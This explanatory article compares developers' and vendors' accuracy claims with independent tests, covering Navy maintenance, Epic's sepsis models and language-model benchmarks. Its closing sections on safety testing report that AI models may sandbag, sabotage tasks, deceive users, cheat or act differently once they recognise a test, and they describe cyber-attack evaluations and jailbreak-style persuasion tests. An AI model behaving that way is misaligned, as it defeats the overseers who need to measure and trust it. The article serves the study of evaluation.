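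Episodes in which Navy pilots were impaired in flight, for instance by lack of oxygen, rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017 across several types of jet. In one of the most striking results, the Navy reports that episodes fell by about 80% after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019. The tool may well deserve much of the credit, but a service in the middle of a crisis usually tries several remedies, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by better ones anyway.

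The Navy was the only service with measures designed for predictive maintenance. It tracked how much of its maintenance was reactive, preventive or predictive, and aimed to cut the reactive share on one fighter jet from 40% to 20%. The predictive share is a poor measure of how accurate the predictions are, because it also grows when crews act on false alarms.

GAO made 16 recommendations and by January 2026 had closed nine as implemented. Six of the seven still open concern setting measurable goals for predictive maintenance or monitoring its results. The services have made more progress in appointing people to oversee prediction than in finding out whether the predictions are good.

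### Products on sale

Independent tests of commercial failure predictors are hard to find. The private-industry figures in GAO's report come from the industry itself. One airline claims that more than 95% of its maintenance prompts are valid. Readers can't interpret that figure without knowing who judged the prompts and whether a serviced part counted as a prevented failure. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how many failures came without a prompt.

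Companies sometimes enter sealed competitions. The runner-up in the 2008 engine challenge adapted a proprietary algorithm from BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, and Mitsubishi Electric has entered the DCASE task. These entries were tested on simulated engines and laboratory recordings, and the results don't apply to any product a plant manager can buy. Managers who want an independent figure for a product will usually have to produce it themselves. The simplest way is to record the product's alarms for some months on machines whose breakdowns would do little harm.

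## What did hospitals find when they tested a vendor's models?

Hospitals have published independent accuracy figures, which plant managers lack. Epic, which supplies medical records software, trains each of its predictive models on data from a few hospitals and then offers it to all its customers, who can check Epic's figures on their own patients. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 of these checks, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with the AUROCs in Epic's documentation.

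| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Sites behind Epic's figure | Pooled outside AUROC | Range of outside results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | Not stated | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Death in the coming months (end-of-life model) | 0.89 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
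| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 3 | 0.89 | One study |

The gap is at least 0.11 for the first three models, 0.03 for readmission and 0.01 for the last two. Medical models typically lose about 0.05 in outside tests, so three of Epic's models fell much more than usual and three fell less. A buyer could not have corrected Epic's figures by subtracting a fixed amount from each.

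The choice of patients explains part of the end-of-life model's gap. The model scored 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or older, but 0.71 and 0.73 in two tests that covered only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because so many are seriously ill. The large test included 99% of the people but counts for only about a third of the pooled figure, because the pooling method gives studies similar weight when their results differ this much. For older adults in general, the gap is therefore closer to 0.07 than to 0.13. The choice of patients doesn't explain the missed-appointments model's gap in the same way, since that model scored lower in ordinary primary care (0.58) than among people with HIV (0.65).

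### Why Epic's intervals are too narrow for a new hospital

Epic reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.74 for its readmission model's score. All the data came from one site, so the interval shows only how much the score might change with a different sample of patients from that site. Patel and colleagues list seven external results for this model, and none falls within the interval.

The first sepsis model's performance varied considerably between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues tested it in 2023 at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 hospital visits. The AUROCs were 0.54, 0.56, 0.60, 0.66, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72. Each hospital had enough patients that its confidence interval was only about 0.01 to 0.03 wide.

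If a vendor had tested the model at only three of these hospitals, the average score could have been anywhere from 0.57 (the three worst) to 0.71 (the three best). Even with all nine, the score at a tenth hospital is hard to predict. The nine scores have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If hospitals' scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.60 to 0.71, but the interval for a single new hospital runs from 0.49 to 0.82. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs the wider interval, but vendors usually publish something like the interval for the mean.

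The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. At the two hospitals with the lowest scores, 12% of visits involved sepsis, compared with 4% to 8% at the others. Sepsis is probably harder to pick out where most patients are already very sick; a higher sepsis rate does not by itself lower the AUROC.

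But variation between hospitals cannot easily explain the whole gap, because all 11 outside results that Patel and colleagues pooled for this model fell below Epic's interval.

### What went wrong with the first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other conditions. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

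In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh blamed the outcome labels. Epic had identified sepsis patients from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which sepsis cases clinicians would notice, and when. Singh added that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

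An outside test by Cull and colleagues supports this. They too identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and they found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's interval (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

A second problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. The score jumps a few minutes later, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at three. A test that counts every score before three o'clock would credit the model with an early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

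*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The team scored the same model on these stays three times, each time counting fewer of its predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
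|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model is no better than a coin flip. Kamran and colleagues conclude that its predictions mostly reflected what clinicians already suspected. But predicting earlier is harder for any model because fewer test results are available. The team therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the last two rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 suggests that more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 would have happened even if it hadn't relied on orders.

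The third suspected cause is that Epic developed the model at only three health-care organisations. Even 405,000 visits are a poor substitute for more hospitals, just as extra recordings were a poor substitute for more bearings. Hospitals also change. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals when covid-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Nobody has measured how much each of the three causes contributed to the gap.

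### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do first, and had chosen a low threshold suitable for a rapid response team but not for ordinary doctors and nurses. The threshold objection is reasonable for the false alarms, although the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. It does not apply to the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

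Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported that such patients made up only 7% of sepsis cases. About 2,500 of the stays involved sepsis, and 183 is about 7% of that, so both sides seem to be describing the same result. The model raised alerts in roughly 6,900 stays, or about 38 stays for each of these patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden each alert puts on staff.

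Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It released version 2 in 2022. Documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show three changes that correspond closely to the three suspected causes: Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, relied less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

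When later studies criticised Epic's sepsis model, Epic replied, correctly, that they had tested the old version, but many hospitals were still using it. In May 2025, 125 organisations ran version 1 and 78 ran version 2. Two county hospitals in Houston switched on version 1 in December 2022, months after its replacement came out. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency visits there during 2023. The model flagged 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six hours before onset, and half of its alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

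Epic also replied that the old model helped patients, which, if true, matters more than its AUROC. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that hospitals had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

The 44% figure is weak evidence. It comes from Cull and colleagues, who used billing codes to identify sepsis patients and compared deaths before and after one health system introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues point out that alerts can lead staff to record milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 serious cases a year, of whom 200 die, and then also starts recording 500 mild cases, all of whom survive. The odds of death fall from 200:800 to 200:1,300, or by 38%, although the number of deaths hasn't changed. Studies disagree about whether the alerts lead to faster antibiotic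 treatment. Epic (2021) cites an independent study that found faster treatment and better outcomes, while Kamran and colleagues cite one by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in timing.

### Version 2

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. All four had tuned the model on their own past patients. Epic staff had told the researchers that the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at Epic's three test sites. At the four health systems it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so the gap had closed, and at two of them the model scored higher than in Epic's tests. Bias in Epic's favour is unlikely to explain these results, because the team included Wong, Singh and Lyons, who had all published critical results on version 1.

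The team set the threshold at each system to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC per prediction, next four hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Positive predictive value per prediction, next four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
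| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The excluded patients met the sepsis criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's unreliable scores for such patients during that hour, so the researchers had no scores to test. Excluding these patients is fair for measuring how well the model predicts, since they were nearly septic on arrival. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis cases the model will catch in advance has to count them as misses. The 60% then falls to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

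The thresholds also differ widely, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 beat it at every system. But version 1 also scored much higher here than in the earlier outside tests, where it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and its highest score exceeded the top of Epic's interval. The earlier tests mostly covered admitted patients, while this one included many emergency patients who soon went home and were easy to rank as low risk. The definition of sepsis and the exclusions had also changed. Part of the apparent rise from 0.65 to about 0.87 therefore comes from an easier test.

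At Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, the measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model depended heavily on the patients included and the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 visits, so its alerts could not influence treatment. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the international definition that Epic used for training, 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, and 0.85 under one used for public-health surveillance. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home. Among those admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75.

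Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was no lower when the team counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, which suggests that the redesign reduced the model's reliance on those orders. But it fell to 0.75 when the team counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

### Scoring per patient and per prediction

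The table gives two ranges of positive predictive value, 13% to 26% and 2% to 4%, for the same model on the same visits. Version 2 scores each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and researchers can turn these scores into a test result in two ways.

Per-patient scoring counts each hospital visit once. Researchers check whether the model's highest score reached the threshold, using only scores from before sepsis began if the patient developed it, and scores from the whole visit otherwise. Per-prediction scoring counts every score separately, and a score that reaches the threshold is correct only if sepsis begins within a set time, such as four hours.

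Suppose the model flags ten patients, and each one's score stays above the threshold for five hours, which amounts to 20 predictions per patient. Two of the ten develop sepsis. One patient's high scores stopped a day before onset, while the other's stopped two hours before, so eight of that patient's 20 high scores fell within the last four hours before onset.

| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
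| Flagged | 10 | 200 |
| Correct | 2 | 8 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 4% |

Both figures are correct. The first is useful to a hospital that adds each flagged patient to a watch list once, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who sees a high score and must decide whether to act now. The Houston study shows a similar effect with a single set of alerts: 7.6% were correct when counting only sepsis in the next six hours, compared with 31.4% when counting sepsis at any time during the stay, including before the alert.

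*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The model gave six false alerts for every correct one when measured per patient and 24 when measured per prediction. The difference is unlikely to be limited to sepsis models, since *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, 2023) also reports that Epic's deterioration model performed differently under the two methods.

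Tuttle and colleagues argue that per-patient scoring is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically stayed only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

The second of these biases can also work against a model. Suppose a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance of a false alarm each hour, independent of the other hours. The chance of at least one false alarm is 5% over five hours but 58% over 86 hours. In Kamran and colleagues' test, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while half of the sepsis cases began within five hours of admission. Patients without sepsis therefore had far more time in which to get a high score. This may partly explain why version 1 scored below 0.5 in that test, and why even a simple model based on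 vital signs did no better than chance.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours so that staff have fewer to handle. In the four-system study, silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour rule, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that patients who later developed sepsis often triggered an early false alarm, which then silenced a later, useful alert.

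### Did local tuning close the gap?

Epic recommends tuning version 2 on at least 35,000 local visits. The four systems in the February 2026 study all did so, as did Mass General Brigham, which used about 250,000. None of them compared tuned and untuned copies of the model, so their good results, often used as a reason to recommend tuning, don't show whether it helped. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the untuned model.

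Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned model, and its per-patient AUROC of 0.86 was at the top of the range Epic gave for its own sites, so the redesign alone may have closed the gap on that measure.

Tuning looks more valuable when accuracy is measured per prediction, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for the tuned models and 0.62 for the untuned one. But the teams calculated these figures differently. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, did not improve the model's result. The other teams appear to have pooled all hours, in which case higher early scores would raise the AUROC.

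Tuning also makes this test closer to temporal validation than to a test at an unfamiliar site, because each hospital helped to build the model by training it on its own records, then tested it on its later patients. The scores from the four systems belong to four different models, each tested where it was tuned. They are good forecasts for those hospitals but a weaker guide to how version 2 would perform at a hospital that installs it without tuning, perhaps because the hospital has too few patients.

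A hospital could settle the question by silently running tuned and untuned copies of the model on the same patients for a few months and scoring both the same way.

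## Do language-model benchmark scores hold up when others run them?

Language models are much easier to retest than hospital software. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks are public, so anyone who can download a model, or pay to use it over the internet, can repeat its developer's test without recruiting patients. But two people who give the same model the same questions can get very different scores, because a benchmark leaves many choices to the tester.

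### Why the set-up matters

The tester first has to write a prompt that tells the model what to do and how to present its answer. If the grading program looks for a letter in brackets and the model writes out the correct option in words, the program marks the answer wrong. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that prompt formatting can cut a model's score from 60% to almost nothing. For multiple-choice questions, testers can instead check which option the model gives the highest probability, which may produce a different score.

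The tester also sets the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model can write. For tasks such as repairing software, the model needs a harness (or scaffold), a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Some harnesses have better tools than others. If the answers are too open-ended for an answer key, the tester may use a second language model to grade them, and the choice of grader can also change the score.

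Testers can also give a model several attempts at each problem. Suppose a model always solves five of a benchmark's 100 problems, solves each of another 20 a quarter of the time, and never solves the other 75.

| Scoring rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% |
| Eight attempts, and the most common answer counts | 18% |
| Eight attempts, and any correct answer counts | 23% |

(The middle row assumes that no two wrong answers are the same.) All three scores are correct, but only the first predicts how often a user who asks once will get a right answer.

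Scores are fairly stable when the set-up stays the same. According to Lambert, the team behind the open model Olmo 3 found that most of its benchmark scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points between runs. Different prompts or sampling settings can cause bigger changes, and AI companies don't fully document theirs. Lambert therefore advises readers to treat two models as equal if their scores in different companies' announcements differ only slightly.

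### How often do outsiders check?

Most scores have no second party's result to compare them with. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed a database that in June 2026 held 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in those results, only one party had reported a score.

For the other 1.8%, the team flagged a divergence when the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the measure's range, which is 5 points on a percentage scale. They give two figures for how often this happened.

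| | Pairs | Metric groups |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | One model on one benchmark, reported by more than one party | One model on one benchmark by one measure, reported by more than one organisation |
| Number | About 900 | 181 |
| Number that diverge | About 65 (7.2%) | 94 (51.9%) |

The figures differ so much because most of the 900 pairs seem to have no two scores on the same measure. For example, one organisation may report "accuracy" on a general-knowledge test called MMLU-Pro while another reports "COT correct", and the database treats these as separate measures. Such a pair cannot be flagged, so it counts as agreement. The 7.2% therefore underestimates how often testers disagree when their scores are comparable. The 51.9% is a better estimate, but it comes from only 181 groups, which are not a random sample.

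Some of the 94 divergences may not be real. The team used software to match the different names that organisations give to the same model or benchmark. In a manual check, the software was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some of the compared scores may come from different tests. The models may also differ. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

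The 5-point threshold also does not account for sampling error, but chance probably explains few of the divergences. If two testers use the same set-up and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top of the Olmo 3 range, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points. That difference will exceed 5 points only about 2% of the time. Scores vary more on benchmarks with very few questions.

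None of these headline figures shows whether developers or outsiders scored higher. The Llama example is a disagreement between two outside organisations. Another is GPT-5's score on the mathematics test MATH-500, which ranges from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The study is good evidence that scores depend on who runs the test, but not that developers exaggerate.

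Readers usually can't tell why scores differ because the settings are missing. For the 180 pairs with scores from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as temperature and the token limit, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them. Part of this difference may come from how results reach the database. Many outsiders use standard testing programs that can record the settings automatically, whereas a setting that a developer mentions in a long report may never be copied into the database.

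Agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task with tools, have the highest share of results reported only by the developer, at 15.1%. The harness also matters most in these tests.

### What developers put in their reports

When a company releases a model, its report usually compares the model with rivals. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In eight reports, the developers reran the rival models under one set-up, and in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. If a developer tunes the prompt for its own model and copies a rival's score from a test with a worse prompt, its model may look better than it is.

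Two language models read the reports for Türkoğlu, and a third settled disagreements. A program confirmed that the passages they quoted exist, but no person has checked their judgements. The sample also leaves out models without a linked paper, which are the least documented, so outside tests may be even rarer among open models in general.

People who try to reproduce published scores on their own computers sometimes fall slightly short. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussions on Hugging Face. Twelve were about benchmarks, and about half of those involved trouble reproducing a score. One user got 66.64 instead of the published 68.4. These discussions are weak evidence of how common the problem is, since people whose results match have less reason to post.

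### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 and reported that the model could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The next-best model had solved 2%. The research institute Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

The gap is about 15 points using OpenAI's higher figure, but roughly zero using a lower figure that was also in OpenAI's December results and matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The version that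 OpenAI later sold was also different, and OpenAI said it had been "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

Epoch suggested that the difference may have arisen because OpenAI used a better scaffold, more computing power, or different problems. Epoch tested o3 on 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180.

The different problem set cannot explain the whole gap if the 290 problems include all of the original 180. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If o3 had solved those 45 and none of the 110 added problems, it would have scored 15.5%, well above 10%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the model, the scaffold, the computing power or chance. Nobody has published a test that changes these one at a time.

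So the 25% was a real result, but it did not predict well what customers would get. Chen's remark gave careful listeners a reason to expect a lower score, but they couldn't tell from it how much lower.

Epoch was also less independent than it first appeared. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems and that Epoch had not explained the relationship clearly enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch kept a separate set private. Epoch still published a score that embarrassed OpenAI.

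### When the outsider's score is too low

An independent score can also be wrong. Epoch AI runs its own version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in open-source software. In February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, the computing environment and the token limits, then retested important models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved "significantly". At least part of any earlier gap between Epoch's scores and higher ones from developers could therefore have come from Epoch's weaker set-up.

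Epoch describes its set-up in unusual detail. The prompt tells the model which tools it has, how many tokens it may use, and not to change the tests that will grade its work. Without that last instruction, the grader would reject a sensible repair that a model might make while also renaming part of the program. Epoch also cuts off internet access and deletes the later history of each program, which contains the human repair. If a tester skipped these steps, the model could score higher by looking up the answer.

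Some set-up differences hardly affect scores. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477. Leaving out Epoch's 16 could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model solved every other task and none of those. When Epoch checked the effect on one model's published result, the score changed by 0.1 points.

### Contamination

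The developer and the outsider can also agree on a score that is too high. Contamination is a form of leakage in which a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident because companies train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. An outsider who reruns a contaminated benchmark will get the same inflated score as the developer.

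OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. The company had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to draw out details that a model could know only from training. All three models could reproduce the human-written fix or specific details of the problem description for some tasks. This proves that they had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result.

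The other reason was that many tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required the repair to use a particular name that was not in the task description. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks that were difficult for o3. But the 82 flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500, whereas Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

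The two problems interact. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%, and the record had already reached 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit. Near that ceiling, one of the few ways to gain points is to use details that the task description leaves out. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The model's written reasoning for one of them included a setting that the description did not require and correctly identified the later software version that had introduced it.

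Outside researchers can look for contamination by changing details of old questions, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem, and checking whether scores fall. Lambert cautions that a fall does not prove contamination, since the model may only have become used to a certain format. Questions that have never been online are a safer test, but they are expensive to write and lose this advantage once anyone publishes them.

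### Selective submission

Developers can also choose which models to submit to an outside test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The test was independent in the sense that Meta did not cast the votes or calculate the scores. But Meta chose which variant's score to publish, which made that score subject to the winner's curse, and only the website's records could show how many other variants Meta had tried.

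## Do developers' safety tests agree with outside safety tests?

An AI company wants a high score when it measures accuracy, so it has good reason to fix a poor prompt or harness that lowers the score. The same faults lower the score in a test for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, but there a low score is reassuring. A tester who makes little effort will make the model look safe, and the company has less reason to look for the mistake.

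A worrying gap is also negative rather than positive when a test measures a dangerous ability. If a developer reports that its model completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks and an outsider reports 30%, the gap is −20 points, and the developer has understated the danger.

However, developers don't always want low scores, because a frightening result can also help advertise a capable product. Anthropic suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, was too dangerous for public release, and the journalist Tom Quinn called the model "much-hyped".

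### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists its elicitation methods: writing better prompts, adjusting settings such as temperature, training the model further on similar tasks, getting past its safeguards, and giving it tools. AISI admitted that it was a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a determined user could.

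Test results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still making progress at that limit. A lower limit would have made the model look less capable, and a higher one would probably have made it look more capable.

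The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a model has a 30% chance of success per attempt, a tester who tries three times has a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no success. Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, since a model with a 25% chance of success per attempt would fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Mythos Preview could not complete a second AISI simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the office-network parts, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower a month later, in 3 of 10 attempts.

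Elicitation can also exaggerate an ability. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, the score is inflated because they have picked the best of many candidates, so AISI keeps separate tasks for each. Its simulated networks also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The 3 successes in 10 therefore show that the model can take over a small, badly defended network, but not what it could do to a well-defended one.

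### Evaluation awareness

Some safety evaluations measure whether a model tends to do things like sabotage work or deceive its user. These evaluations can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI asks whether a model is "acting more aligned because it knows it's in an alignment evaluation".

Suppose a model sabotages 5% of its tasks in ordinary use, but recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests and sabotages none of those. The measured rate of sabotage will be 5% × 20%, or 1%. If the developer and an outside evaluator use equally recognisable scenarios, both will report 1%, a fifth of the true rate.

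If the model recognises only 40% of the outsider's scenarios, the outsider will report 3%. The developer then appears to be hiding two thirds of the problem, although both sides counted correctly. So a model may be unsafe even when the two tests agree, and a careful developer may still get a different result from an outsider.

A model that detects a test may also deliberately underperform or conceal what it can do, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls sandbagging. OpenAI let several outside groups read its models' written reasoning to look for sandbagging. This method works only while the reasoning stays readable, and OpenAI's researchers warn elsewhere that it may not. They study a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. Researchers can look for metagaming without first establishing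 what the model believes about its situation.

Testers can also change features of a scenario and see whether the model's behaviour changes. AISI did this when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for self-preservation and evaluation awareness, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

Outside testers face the same problem. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly cheat and learn when they are being evaluated, which leaves testers to guess how a model would behave if it thought nobody was watching.

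### When two rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests. The testers were independent of the models' developers but worked for a competitor.

OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's findings on OpenAI's models resembled OpenAI's own. In both companies' tests, reasoning models such as o3, which reason at length before answering, were more robust. Anthropic also found weaknesses, including cooperation with misuse and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user), and OpenAI said that these matched its existing research priorities. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* also reports that both companies found the reasoning models harder to misuse than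 general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

This agreement, as judged by OpenAI, is about which models did better, not how often they misbehaved. Anthropic had used different tests, so its scores could not be compared directly with OpenAI's.

OpenAI's tests of Claude show how hard it would be to compare developers' safety tests with outside ones. In one test, a system message gives the model a rule and the user tries to talk it into breaking the rule. People had found the persuasive conversations by probing particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3, which OpenAI had expected because the conversations targeted its own models' weak points. The test therefore put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, whereas the danger with an accuracy benchmark is that developers fit their model to the test and raise its score.

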